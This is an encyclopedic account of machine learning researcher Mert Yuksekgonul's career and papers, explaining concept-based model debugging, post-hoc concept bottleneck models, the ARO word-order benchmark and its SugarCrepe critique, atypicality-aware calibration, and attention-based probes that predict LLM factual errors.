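# Mert Yuksekgonul: career and research, from concept-based interpretability to AI that learns at test time

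## Education, collaborators and positions

Mert Yuksekgonul is a machine learning researcher who studied at Boğaziçi University in Istanbul and then did doctoral work in computer science at Stanford University, advised by James Zou and Carlos Guestrin. Yuksekgonul first studied why models fail, then moved towards systems that use feedback to produce better answers. One early paper described post-hoc concept bottleneck models, a way to rebuild a trained image classifier around properties that people can name, such as stripes. Another used a test to show that models for matching images with text are often insensitive to word order. A third linked the factual errors of large language models to signals inside those models.

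Two later systems, TextGrad and TTT-Discover, reached a wider audience. TextGrad, which *Nature* published in 2025, uses written criticism from an LLM to improve the parts of an AI system. TTT-Discover continues training an LLM while it works on one open problem. In *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026) report that it achieved new best results in mathematics, GPU programming, algorithm contests and biology. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) uses the method as an example of learning from a reward that the problem supplies, rather than from agreement among a model's own answers.

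### Undergraduate research

According to a personal homepage from the third year of the doctorate, Yuksekgonul started in machine learning by working with Mustafa Baydogan at Boğaziçi. Their joint paper is on multiple-instance learning, in which a label applies to a whole bag of examples rather than to each example, as it would in ordinary classification, and it is not known which examples account for the label. In the textbook case, a drug molecule can take many shapes, and chemists know whether the molecule binds to its target but not which shape binds.

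A classifier for such data needs a way to turn a bag of any size into a description of fixed length. One way is to use prototypes, which are reference points in the space of examples. Measuring how close a bag comes to each of twenty prototypes, for example, gives a list of twenty numbers that any standard classifier can take. Prototypes can be fixed beforehand, for instance by clustering the data, but Yuksekgonul, Ozgur Emre Sivrikaya and Baydogan learned them end to end, which means that training adjusts the prototypes and the classifier together to reduce the classifier's errors. They presented the work at a 2019 workshop of NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences, and published it in a Turkish engineering journal in 2021. The models in the later concept papers also score an input against a set of reference items and predict from the scores, but prototypes, unlike concepts, have no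 names and are hard for a person to interpret.

Yuksekgonul next worked with Mackenzie Mathis, Alexander Mathis and Matthias Bethge, in the Bethge Lab in Tübingen and the Adaptive Motor Control Lab (Harvard and EPFL). They studied pose estimation, the task of locating an animal's body parts in an image. A network that does this well for the horses in its training data may do badly on a new horse or a blurred frame. *Pretraining boosts out-of-domain robustness for pose estimation*, which appeared at the computer vision conference WACV in 2021, examines whether pretraining helps with this problem. In pretraining, the network learns to classify ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, before it learns poses.

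ImageNet pretraining did help. On a later homepage, Yuksekgonul wrote that among architectures pretrained on ImageNet, those that score higher on ImageNet also do better at pose estimation, on both familiar and unfamiliar data. Stronger ImageNet models also generalised better from one species to another. The team built a benchmark, Horse-C, to test pose estimation on corrupted images, and pretraining improved performance there too. Yuksekgonul was the fourth of seven authors, so the paper is better evidence of early research training than of a personal research agenda. But the Stanford papers on reliability return to its concern that a model's accuracy on familiar data may not hold on other data.

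Yuksekgonul's last undergraduate research position was with Xavier Boix at MIT, in the Poggio and Sinha labs. None of Yuksekgonul's selected publications is with Boix.

### The doctorate and its collaborators

Yuksekgonul probably began the doctorate in 2021, which would make 2023–24 the third year. These estimates rest on the paper lists on the two homepages, neither of which has a date. The third-year page already gives ICLR 2024 as the venue of one paper, and the fourth-year page still lists TextGrad as a preprint, which it was until 2025.

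Zou is the most frequent co-author, appearing on ten of the sixteen papers on the later homepage. Zou aims to make AI more "reliable, human-compatible and statistically rigorous" and has a special interest in human disease and health, according to *James Zou*, a Stanford profile page from the Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute. Some of the joint papers are about explaining and correcting models in general, while others supply medical data and models. Zhi Huang and Federico Bianchi led one of the medical projects, PLIP, an image-and-text model for pathology trained on 208,414 images with descriptions, many of them from doctors' posts on Twitter. Beyond the work with Zou, Yuksekgonul was one of more than fifty collaborators on Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM), a Stanford project that measures the capabilities, limitations and risks of language models.

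According to Stanford University's *Carlos Ernesto Guestrin*, Guestrin co-founded the machine learning company Turi and became a senior director at Apple after Apple acquired it. Guestrin's team also released XGBoost, a popular tool for prediction, and LIME, which explains a single prediction by fitting a simple model in its neighbourhood. Zou is the adviser on the papers that explain model mistakes, though LIME seems to make Guestrin a natural partner for them. Guestrin's name appears on later papers, first a 2023 paper on what a model's confidence leaves out, then TextGrad and TTT-Discover.

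In summer 2023, Yuksekgonul interned with Besmira Nushi in the Adaptive Systems and Interaction group at Microsoft Research. It is the only internship listed on either homepage. Three papers with Nushi followed, including the one on factual errors and KITAB, a test of how well LLMs retrieve information that must meet several conditions. These two papers treat a question as a set of constraints that a correct answer must satisfy. With the factual-error paper, Yuksekgonul's work as lead author also shifted from image models towards LLMs.

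Bianchi is the collaborator who links the periods, as a co-author of the word-order paper and PLIP in 2023 and later of TextGrad and TTT-Discover. By January 2026 Bianchi was at Together AI, an AI company where Zou had a second affiliation. Dan Jurafsky, a Stanford linguist and computer scientist, worked with Bianchi and Zou on the word-order paper and on a study of how well LLMs negotiate. Mirac Suzgun led the same group on Dynamic Cheatsheet, which gives an LLM a memory of useful strategies that it keeps between questions. The ACL Anthology, an archive of research on language processing, lists that paper on its page *Mert Yuksekgonul*, along with a 2025 study by Batu El, Yuksekgonul and Zou of AI agents that design other agents. Yuksekgonul is second author on both.

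Yu Sun brought the idea behind TTT-Discover. In *Test-Time Training*, a talk at the University of Washington, Sun (2026) began by pointing out that developers train most models before any test question arrives and then stop updating them, although the goal of the training is to answer those questions well. Test-time training continues after the question arrives. Sun worked at NVIDIA and was also a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford sponsored by Guestrin, so his research and Yuksekgonul's had an adviser in common. Yuksekgonul and colleagues list five core contributors to TTT-Discover, including Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and Sun, and name Zou and Guestrin as joint advisers, so it is hard to credit the method to any one of them.

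### Honours

Machine learning researchers publish mostly through conferences, where most accepted papers get only a poster. A few papers receive a distinction. For an oral, the authors give a talk at the conference, and a spotlight is usually the next distinction down.

At ICLR 2023, the word-order paper was an oral and the paper on post-hoc concept bottleneck models was a spotlight. Yuksekgonul describes orals as the top 5% of accepted papers and spotlights as the top 25%. These percentages exclude rejected papers, so each group is a smaller share of all submissions.

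The paper on confidence earned a contributed talk at an ICLR 2023 workshop on trustworthy machine learning and was published at NeurIPS later that year. TextGrad first circulated as a preprint. It then came out in *Nature* as *Optimizing generative AI by backpropagating language model feedback*, according to Stanford University's publication list for Yuksekgonul. All of these honours reflect what reviewers and editors thought of a paper when it was new, not whether other researchers later confirmed or used it.

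### Last known position and stated aims

Yuksekgonul's most recent dated affiliation is Stanford, given as the correspondence address on the January 2026 paper TTT-Discover. It is unclear whether the doctorate was complete by then. Stanford's 2024–25 profile of Carlos Ernesto Guestrin lists Yuksekgonul among the doctoral students whose dissertations Guestrin co-advised. The 2025–26 version omits the name without giving a reason. A completed degree, a change of adviser or a gap in the records could each explain the omission, and the January paper dates from the same academic year as the later profile.

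In the third year, Yuksekgonul placed the research "in the intersection between alignment and creativity", where alignment means getting AI systems to act as people intend. Yuksekgonul also described the work "so far" as making models "more reliable, and their failures more predictable". A year later, Yuksekgonul called this "earlier work" and wrote of working on "self-improving and self-moderating AI systems". Nearly the same phrase appears in Yuksekgonul's profile on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data.

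TextGrad, Dynamic Cheatsheet and TTT-Discover all fit the theme of self-improvement. Self-moderation and creativity are harder to match with papers, because Yuksekgonul defines neither term and no title on the later list uses them. Yuksekgonul's enjoyment of thinking about "abstraction, concepts, and compositionality in humans and machines" has stayed constant. Compositionality is the way the meaning of a whole depends on its parts and their arrangement. Yuksekgonul does not state a view on AI risk or governance on either homepage.

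### Embeddings, language models and attention

Much of this research looks inside neural networks, where everything takes the form of numbers. A network converts each input into a list of numbers, the input's *embedding*, and does its further work on that list. One can picture the list as an arrow in a space with hundreds of dimensions. Training tends to give similar arrows to inputs that call for similar treatment, and so distances and directions in the space come to carry meaning. A common measure of likeness between two embeddings $u$ and $v$ is cosine similarity,

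$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|},$$

which is 1 when the arrows point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. A *vision-language model* such as CLIP embeds pictures and sentences in one shared space. A photograph of a horse then lies closer to the words "a photo of a horse" than to a sentence about a bridge. A *concept*, meaning a property that people can name, can correspond to a direction in such a space: photographs with stripes tend to lie further along it than photographs without.

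An LLM works on text in pieces called tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. A program picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole text is the product of these steps:

$$p(x_1,\dots,x_n) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}).$$

The numbers that determine these probabilities are the model's weights. Training changes them, and in ordinary use they stay fixed.

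To predict well, the model has to bring information forward from earlier in the text. In "The capital of France is", the final position needs something from "France". *Attention* is the mechanism that supplies it. For each position $i$ the model computes a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$, each of them a list of numbers. It compares the query at position $i$ with the keys at that position and all earlier ones:

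$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{l \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_l/\sqrt{d})}.$$

Here $d$ is the length of the keys. The weights $a_{ij}$ are positive and add up to one, and position $i$ receives the average of the values $v_j$ under those weights. An LLM does this many times in parallel in every layer, so a word can receive a lot of attention in one of these computations and almost none in another. A large weight on "France" shows that the model drew on that position, but doesn't guarantee that the information it received was enough to produce "Paris".

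## Explaining model mistakes with human concepts, 2022–2023

When an image classifier labels a zebra as a dog, its developer has little information about why. The model returns probabilities computed from an embedding, which is made up of unlabelled numbers. Developers usually look through many misclassified pictures and guess what they have in common. The guess matters because different causes need different repairs. A developer can correct the colours of a photograph before it reaches the model, but a model that recognises dogs by the snow around them may need retraining. Researchers call a link like this, which holds in the training data but not elsewhere, a spurious correlation.

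### Finding the concept behind a mistake

In *Meaningfully Debugging Model Mistakes using Conceptual Counterfactual Explanations*, Abid, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2021) proposed a way to calculate an explanation for a model's mistake instead of guessing at one. Abubakar Abid and Yuksekgonul were joint first authors, and the paper appeared at the ICML conference in 2022. A counterfactual explanation identifies what would have had to be different for the model to answer correctly. Their method looks for changes to concepts, whereas many earlier methods looked for changes to pixels, which users find hard to interpret.

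The method first finds a direction in the embedding space for each concept. For stripes, the user runs 100 images with stripes and 100 without through the network, then trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets of embeddings. The direction at right angles to the classifier's flat boundary points towards "more stripes". Been Kim and colleagues had introduced these directions in 2018 as concept activation vectors. The images can come from any dataset, so the user does not need the model's training data. The team began with 170 concepts, including objects, settings, textures and image qualities such as blurriness, and kept the 168 that a linear classifier could detect with at least 70% accuracy.

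The next step splits the network into a part $b$, which turns an image $x$ into an embedding, and a part $t$, which turns the embedding into class probabilities. For a misclassified image with correct label $y$, the method searches for one weight $w_i$ per concept:

$$\min_{w}\ \mathcal{L}\Big(y,\ t\big(b(x)+\sum_i w_i\,\tilde c_i\big)\Big)+\alpha\|w\|_1+\beta\|w\|_2,\qquad w_i^{\min}\le w_i\le w_i^{\max}.$$

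Here $\tilde c_i$ is the direction for concept $i$, scaled so that a weight of 1 adds the largest amount of the concept seen in the example images. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ is small when the model gives the correct label a high probability. The two penalties keep most weights near zero, so the explanation includes only a few concepts. The limits on $w_i$ keep the change realistic by preventing the search from adding water to a picture that already contains it, or more redness than any example had.

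In the paper's opening example, a model labels a zebra as an African hunting dog. The search gives *stripes* a large positive weight and *polka dots* and *dogness* negative weights. This means the model would have labelled the zebra correctly if its embedding had contained more of the *stripes* concept and less of the other two.

That sounds plausible but could still be wrong, so the team also tested the method on mistakes whose cause they knew. They trained 20 classifiers to recognize five kinds of animal, and in each classifier's training data, one animal always appeared with the same object or setting. In one case, every dog was in snow. When that model misclassified a dog without snow, the method should identify snow as the missing concept. Snow was among its top three concepts for every test image misclassified in that case, and across all 20 models the planted concept was in the top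 three 95% of the time. The rate was 2% for three concepts picked at random and 73% for CoCoX, an earlier concept-based method. A simpler version of the team's own method, which tries one concept at a time, reached 91%, so searching over all concepts jointly added only a little.

The medical tests were closer to real use. One classifier was trained on 259 images of allergic contact dermatitis on the lightest skin tones but only 24 on dark skin. In 23 of 24 mistakes on dark skin, *dark skin type* was among the three concepts with the most negative weights. Another model was trained to detect collapsed lungs using only frontal chest X-rays. In all 150 side-view mistakes the team sampled, *lateral view* had the most negative weight.

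The method can only name concepts that are in its library. If the true cause is missing, it tends to return a related concept. It also shifts a picture's embedding rather than the picture itself, and the shifted embedding may not correspond to any real photograph. Finally, it does not change the model, so the mistakes remain.

### Rebuilding a classifier around concepts

A concept bottleneck model scores an input on named concepts and predicts from those scores alone, so the explanation is part of the prediction. Pang Wei Koh and colleagues introduced the name in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020). Their models often lose accuracy and need training images with concept labels, which few datasets have. In *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022) showed how to convert an already trained network into a concept bottleneck model.

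The conversion starts with a concept bank, a set of directions $c_1,\dots,c_N$ found in the same way as before, this time from 50 pairs of images per concept. The original network $f$ stays fixed. Its embedding of an image is then projected onto each direction:

$$s_i(x)=\frac{f(x)\cdot c_i}{c_i\cdot c_i}.$$

The result is one score per concept. The directions are generally not at right angles to each other, so the scores overlap. For example, a snowy picture may also score highly on *white*.

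A linear predictor then turns the list of scores $s(x)$ into an answer, $g(x)=w^{\top}s(x)+b$. Training penalises large weights and pushes many weights to zero, which leaves a short list of concepts for each class that a person can read. In a model for skin lesions, the concepts with the largest weights towards "malignant" were blue-whitish veils, atypical pigment networks and irregular streaks, all of which dermatologists associate with melanoma.

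Sometimes the concepts are too few for the task, so the team added a hybrid version. It freezes the concept part and trains a second linear predictor $r$ on the full embedding, so the output becomes $g(x)+r(f(x))$. This residual part is meant to supply what the concepts miss.

If nobody has labelled images for a concept, a vision-language model can supply the direction from text. CLIP's embedding of the word "stripes", for example, can serve as the direction for stripes. The team took the words from ConceptNet, a public database of everyday facts such as "a cat has whiskers". Directions taken from text work less well for specialist terms, which CLIP represents poorly.

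| Task | Original network | Concepts only | Concepts from text | Hybrid, labelled concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 kinds of object) | 0.888 | 0.777 | 0.833 | 0.871 |
| CIFAR-100 (100 kinds of object) | 0.701 | 0.520 | 0.600 | 0.680 |
| COCO-Stuff (objects in scenes) | 0.770 | 0.741 | 0.755 | 0.768 |
| CUB (200 bird species) | 0.612 | 0.588 | – | 0.610 |
| HAM10000 (skin lesions) | 0.963 | 0.947 | – | 0.962 |
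| ISIC (skin lesions, new dataset) | 0.821 | 0.736 | – | 0.801 |

*The scores are accuracy for CIFAR and CUB, mean average precision for COCO-Stuff, and area under the ROC curve for the skin tasks, where 0.5 is chance.*

On HAM10000, a model using eight concepts nearly matched the original network. On ISIC, the score fell from 0.821 to 0.736, a clear loss, although Yuksekgonul and colleagues describe this as a match too. The loss on CIFAR-100 was larger, and concepts from text recovered less than half of it.

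One experiment tested whether people could repair a model by inspecting the concepts it used and deleting some of them. The team built nine classifiers, each trained on images in which one class appeared with a misleading object. For example, every keyboard in the training images appeared with a cat, while the test images had keyboards without cats. Thirty volunteers, chosen to be mostly machine learning practitioners and researchers, saw the ten concepts with the largest positive weights for the affected class and chose which to delete. They did not know what the misleading object was, and saw no accuracy figures until they had finished.

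On average, the 30 volunteers deleted 3.65 concepts in 34 seconds. Accuracy on the affected class rose from 62.0% to 71.9%, while deleting the same number of concepts at random lowered it to 60.4%. Retraining on images from the test setting raised accuracy to 82.4%, so the volunteers achieved about half of that gain without new data. Every volunteer improved the models on average, but only eight improved all nine. The planted correlations were fairly obvious, and it is unclear how well people would do with subtler errors.

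Two related papers extended this work to data and training. One of them, *SkinCon* (Daneshjou, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023), had dermatologists label 3,886 images with 48 clinical concepts, such as "plaque" and "scale", so that researchers could explain or rebuild skin-disease models. In late 2025, *DermETAS-SNA LLM* used the dataset to train image encoders for a dermatology assistant.

*Discover and Cure* (2023), a project led by Shirley Wu with Yuksekgonul and colleagues, introduced a method that finds concepts whose influence on a class varies across groups of training images. If beds are such a concept for cats, the method mixes pictures of beds into the dog images so that the model no longer uses beds to identify cats. It beat the best earlier methods by 7.5% on an object-recognition task and 9.6% on a skin-lesion task.

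### What the concept scores measure

The accuracy table doesn't show whether the score for *stripes* measures stripes, because scores can carry other information from the embedding that the predictor can use. In *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) replaced the concept directions with random ones. On CIFAR-100, bottlenecks with real concepts did about as well as bottlenecks of the same size with random directions.

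If all the embeddings lie in a flat subspace with $m$ dimensions, $m$ random scores are generally enough to reconstruct each embedding exactly, so the predictor can undo the bottleneck and do what the original network did. Real embeddings only roughly fit this assumption, but high accuracy still doesn't show that the concept names are right. The user study is better evidence, because people who chose concepts to delete by name should have done no better than random deletion if the names had been meaningless.

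Concept names can also be wrong without any leakage. Schmalwasser and colleagues tested this on synthetic images of coloured and textured shapes, where they knew the true concepts. They learned concept directions from visually different pictures, such as abstract patterns, and the resulting classifier was 100% accurate. When they replaced its learned predictor with the correct rule for getting from true concepts to classes, accuracy fell to 21%, because the scores did not match the concepts they were named after. This matters for the 2022 method because one of its advertised advantages was that concepts can come from another dataset. As a partial remedy, the same study proposes training a classifier to tell the two datasets apart. The more easily it succeeds, the less the concepts from the other dataset can be trusted. This check needs no concept labels for the new task.

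The residual part raises a different problem because it has no named concepts. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) describes it as keeping the original performance at the cost of faithfulness to the bottleneck. Yuksekgonul and colleagues reported that the residual changed the prediction only when the concepts gave a wrong answer, but acknowledged that it may dominate when there are too few concepts. On CIFAR-100 it raised accuracy from 52% to 68%, so at least 16 of every 100 images were classified correctly only because of the residual.

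The residual also makes editing less effective. In a controlled test, the team deleted a concept they knew was misleading and rescaled the remaining weights. The concepts-only models improved from 65.6% to 75.0%, but the hybrids improved only from 65.7% to 71.3%, probably because the residual still carried traces of the deleted concept. Koh and colleagues had anticipated part of this difficulty in 2020, when they argued that finding a direction that predicts a concept does not show how to change that concept alone inside the model. Deleting a weight in the final predictor avoids the need to do so only if no other score carries the same information.

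Newer versions change where the concepts come from. *Concepts from Representations* (2026) extracts them from the model's own embeddings, which avoids borrowing directions from an unrelated dataset. It uses multimodal language models to summarise and score the concepts, then rebuilds each embedding from a small selection of them. A language model could still give a direction the wrong name. By 2026, showing that a score measures the concept it is named after had replaced accuracy as the main obstacle for post-hoc bottlenecks.

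### Word order in vision-language models

Single words such as "stripes" are easy for CLIP, but the meaning of a sentence also depends on word order. "The horse is eating the grass" has the same words as "the grass is eating the horse". A model that ignores their order treats a sentence as a bag of words. In *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words*, Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022) built a benchmark of more than 50,000 cases to measure how far vision-language models do this.

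They called the benchmark ARO, for attribution, relation and order. Each relation case pairs an image with a true caption and one that reverses the relation, as in the horse and grass example. The attribution cases swap properties between two things, so if a picture shows a crouched cat beside an open door, the false caption makes the cat open and the door crouched. Chance is 50% on both. In the order tasks, which use captions from the standard collections COCO and Flickr30k, the model must pick the original caption over four scrambled versions, so chance is 20%.

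CLIP scored 59% on relations and 62% on attributes. Another model, BLIP, reached 88% on attributes but only 59% on relations, and it gave an 81% probability to the grass eating the horse. X-VLM had the highest relations score, 73%, while Flava scored about 25%, well below chance. On COCO captions, CLIP picked the original 46% of the time and the other three did worse.

These models had done well on retrieval, the standard test, in which a model must find the caption for an image or the image for a caption. The team repeated the test with the words of every caption shuffled. BLIP still ranked a correct caption first for 69% of COCO images, down from 81%. CLIP fell from 50% to 34%, more than the "marginal" loss the paper describes, but still far above chance with thousands of captions to choose from. In most collections, few captions share the same words, so words like "horse" and "grass" are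 usually enough to find the right picture.

CLIP can use the same shortcut during training. It learns from batches of $N$ images and their $N$ captions. It computes the cosine similarity $S_{jk}$ between every image $j$ and caption $k$, and training rewards it for giving the true pairs the highest values. If no other caption in the batch has the same words, the model gains nothing by learning word order.

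The team's remedy was to add hard negatives, wrong answers that closely resemble the right one. For each caption they made a false one by swapping two nouns, adjectives, adverbs or phrases. Each image now has to be matched against $2N$ captions, with a loss of the form

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp(S_{jj}/\tau)}{\sum_{k=1}^{2N}\exp(S_{jk}/\tau)},$$

where $\tau$ is a scale factor. A false caption has no image of its own, so it plays no part in the reverse matching from captions to images. The batches also include images that closely resemble each other. The team fine-tuned CLIP on COCO in this way, on a single graphics card, and called the result NegCLIP. It scored 81% on relations and 86% on COCO word order, while accuracy on ImageNet slipped from 75% to 72%.

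### The criticism of ARO

Most of ARO's false captions are either implausible, such as one in which grass eats a horse, or ungrammatical, because their words are scrambled. A model could therefore reject them without looking at the image. In *SugarCrepe*, Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested two text-only models, one that rates plausibility and one that rates grammar. On each of the four ARO tasks, at least one of the two beat all 17 CLIP models in the comparison.

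| ARO task | Chance | CLIP | CLIP after ordinary fine-tuning | NegCLIP | Better text-only model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relation | 50% | 59% | 63% | 81% | 62% |
| Attribution | 50% | 62% | 65% | 71% | 83% |
| COCO order | 20% | 46% | 36% | 86% | 74% |
| Flickr30k order | 20% | 59% | 50% | 91% | 76% |

*The last column comes from Hsieh and colleagues and the others from Yuksekgonul and colleagues. The two teams got somewhat different scores for the same CLIP model, so small gaps between the columns mean little.*

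The original diagnosis of CLIP still holds despite this criticism, because CLIP did badly on a test that was easier than it looked. NegCLIP's high scores are more doubtful, since it may have learned to spot odd sentences instead of checking captions against images.

To separate the two, Hsieh and colleagues built a new benchmark, also called SugarCrepe. They had ChatGPT write false captions that were fluent and sensible, checked them by hand, and selected cases so that the two text-only models scored no better than chance. NegCLIP had beaten ordinary fine-tuning by about 25 percentage points on swapped captions made by the older procedures, but it led by less than five on SugarCrepe's swapped captions, 75.3% to 70.8%. People scored 99.5% on these.

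NegCLIP's detailed results in the original paper are consistent with this. It scored 100% on "eating" and 99% on "wearing", where the reversed caption is usually absurd. It stayed at 50% on "to the left of" and "to the right of", where both versions are equally sensible, and fell from 56% to 29% on "behind".

These scores are for models from 2021 to 2023 that match images with captions. SugarCrepe left out generative models, which write text about an image, so neither benchmark's published scores measure how well today's multimodal assistants handle word order. Yuksekgonul and colleagues had suggested that CLIP might fail to encode order at all. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) found that the bag-of-words behaviour appears when CLIP compares images with text, but not within either one alone. If so, much of the missing structure may already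 be in the embeddings, and the problem is to align the image embeddings with the text embeddings.

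## Predicting when a model will be wrong, 2023–2024

The concept methods explain a mistake once someone has found it. Most people who use a model don't know the right answer, so they need a warning about which answers to doubt. The usual warning is low confidence, meaning the model gives its chosen answer a low probability. This works only if the model is calibrated, which means about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right.

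### Rare inputs and overconfidence

In *Beyond Confidence*, Yuksekgonul, Zou and colleagues (2023) argued that confidence should come with a measure of how unusual the input is. A classifier may label a photograph of a toy hog as confidently as one of a golden retriever, even if its training data contained many retrievers and hardly any toy hogs. They called the measure atypicality and defined it for an input $x$ as

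$$a_X(x)=-\max_y \log P(X=x\mid Y=y).$$

Here $P(X=x\mid Y=y)$ is how common inputs like $x$ are within class $y$. A picture of a dog is atypical if it is unlike both the usual dogs and the usual members of every other class. Classes also have an atypicality, $a_Y(y)=-\log P(Y=y)$, which is higher when they have fewer training examples. The team estimated the input probabilities by fitting a bell-shaped distribution to the embeddings of each class's training examples. For an LLM, they measured atypicality as the negative log-probability of the prompt.

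They proved that overconfidence grows with atypicality in an idealised case of logistic regression, a simple classifier. A classifier trained on a limited sample tends to give probabilities that are too extreme. This error grows with the size of the classifier's scores, which are larger for unusual inputs because they lie far from the centre of the data. More training data reduces this overconfidence. With rare classes the cause is simpler. The model gives too much probability to the common classes, so it is often confidently wrong about the rare ones.

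ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, fits this pattern on ImageNet. Its calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, was 2.1 percentage points on the most typical fifth of the images and 7.8 on the most atypical fifth. The usual repair, temperature scaling, divides all the log-probabilities by one number, which developers fit on held-out labelled examples. The team found that atypical inputs need a larger number than typical ones, so they let the adjustment vary:

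$$\log P_{\text{new}}(y\mid x)=\phi(a_X(x))\,\log P(y\mid x)+S_y+\text{constant}.$$

The function $\phi$ is quadratic in atypicality, and $S_y$ raises or lowers each class. On the most atypical fifth, ordinary temperature scaling cut the error from 7.8 points to 4.9, and the new method cut it to 3.1. On the most typical fifth, both methods reached 1.8.

The changes were larger when some classes were rare. On a version of ImageNet with very uneven class sizes, accuracy on the rarest fifth of classes rose from 11% to 32%, and calibration error on those classes fell from 32 points to 8. Accuracy on the most common fifth fell from 72% to 63%, but the average over all five groups rose from 44% to 50%. The method also helped Alpaca 7B, a small LLM, sort news articles by topic. On the most atypical quarter of the prompts, accuracy rose from 58.0% to 71.5% and calibration error fell from 20 points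 to 3.

The calibration results support the idea better than the accuracy results do. Rescaling log-probabilities never changes which class has the highest probability, so accuracy could not have risen without the class corrections $S_y$. Comparing the method with temperature scaling therefore can't show how much of the accuracy gain depended on the input's atypicality.

The same doubt applies to a test on skin disease, in which the method improved results for every skin-tone group without using information about skin tone. Its accuracy was 69% in its worst group, while temperature scaling reached 63% in its best, even with a separate temperature for each skin tone. But about 66% of the images in the dataset show inflammatory conditions. A classifier that always answered "inflammatory" would do about as well, and the class corrections may have helped partly by favouring that answer.

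### Factual questions as constraints

Confidence and atypicality help predict whether a model's answer as a whole is right or wrong. During the Microsoft internship, Yuksekgonul worked on breaking factual questions into parts. *Attention Satisfies* (Yuksekgonul, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2023) describes a question as a set of constraints $(C_k, V_k)$. $C_k$ is the string of tokens that names a person or thing in the question, and $V_k$ is a check that returns 1 if the answer meets the constraint and 0 if not. An answer is correct only if every check returns 1.

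A request for a film directed by X that won award Y has two constraints. The constraint tokens are only those that spell the director's name and the award's name. If the model names a film by X that never won Y, its answer meets the director constraint but fails the award constraint.

Such questions were harder for the LLMs in the study when the person or thing was more obscure and when fewer answers would fit. The team judged obscurity by the number of site links on the person or thing's page in Wikidata, a public database.

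The team measured attention to the constraint tokens from the last position in the prompt, $T$, where the model produces the next token. For each head $h$ (one of the parallel attention computations) in layer $\ell$, they recorded the attention weight on each constraint token and kept the largest:

$$A_k^{\ell,h}=\max_{c\in C_k} a_{Tc}^{\ell,h}.$$

They took the largest value because the informative token is not always the last one. For the basketball player Kelly Oubre Jr., the model attended mostly to "Oubre" and very little to "Jr." The smallest model in the study has 32 layers of 32 heads, so it produces 1,024 numbers for each constraint. The largest model produces 5,120.

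The SAT Probe turns these numbers into a probability that the answer meets the constraint:

$$P(V_k=1)=\sigma(w\cdot A_k+b),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The weights $w$ and the constant $b$ come from training on answers already marked right or wrong. With several constraints, the probe multiplies the probabilities of meeting each one, and the predicted chance of error is one minus the product. If the film has a 90% chance of meeting the director constraint and a 50% chance of meeting the award constraint, the predicted chance of error is 55%. Unlike the model's confidence, which is one number for the whole answer, the probe also shows which constraint is in doubt.

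### Results of the SAT Probe

The team tested the 7, 13 and 70 billion parameter versions of Llama-2, a family of LLMs with public weights. They built ten datasets with 44,233 prompts in all. The table gives the results for the largest model. Each score is the chance that a predictor ranks a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing scores 0.50.

| Question | Prompts | Answers right | Popularity | Confidence | SAT Probe | Confidence and attention |
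|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basketball player's birth year | 13,631 | 66% | 0.74 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.91 |
| Film's director | 12,197 | 86% | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| Football club's founding year | 8,825 | 38% | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| Song's performer | 2,813 | 44% | 0.65 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Person's citizenship | 958 | 69% | – | 0.58 | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| Person's mother tongue | 919 | 46% | – | 0.82 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
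| Organisation's headquarters | 756 | 66% | – | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| Book by author and period | 1,492 | 17% | – | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| Word by first and last letter | 1,352 | 36% | – | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| Nobel winner by birthplace | 1,290 | 21% | – | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.73 |

*The last three rows have two constraints each. A dash means that the team had no popularity figures.*

The probe predicted errors better than popularity did wherever the team could compare them, though only slightly better for football clubs. It did better than confidence in four comparisons, worse in five and equally well in one. Confidence was much better at identifying safe answers about basketball players. Of the fifth of answers with the highest confidence, 1% were wrong, compared with 6% of the fifth that the probe rated safest.

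Unlike confidence, the probe also needs marked answers to learn from. Yuksekgonul and colleagues trained one probe on all seven kinds of single-constraint question and described the results as competitive. But with the largest model, its score fell from 0.79 to 0.69 on songs and from 0.77 to 0.71 on football clubs, where popularity alone did better.

The probe can predict an error before the LLM finishes running. An LLM computes its layers in order, so the attention weights from the lower half are available halfway through. If a probe trained on those weights predicts an error, the system can stop the LLM and either decline to answer or pass the question to a larger model. For the two smaller models, probes using half the layers predicted errors about as well as probes using all of them on most datasets. Stopping at that point would halve the LLM's running time on the questions flagged as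 likely errors. For the largest model, using half the layers made the probe's predictions somewhat less accurate.

Stopping makes sense only if most of the suspect answers are wrong. When the largest model named film directors, only 34% of the fifth of answers that the full probe rated least likely to be correct were wrong. Stopping on those answers would have discarded about two right answers for each wrong one.

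### Whether weak attention causes errors

All of this evidence is correlational. Yuksekgonul and colleagues left it to future work to test whether changing the attention weights changes the answers. Weak attention could cause an error by keeping a fact from reaching the final position, or it could be a symptom of the model never having learned the fact. The second explanation fits their finding that attention to a basketball player's name also predicted the player's popularity, with a rank correlation of at least 0.65.

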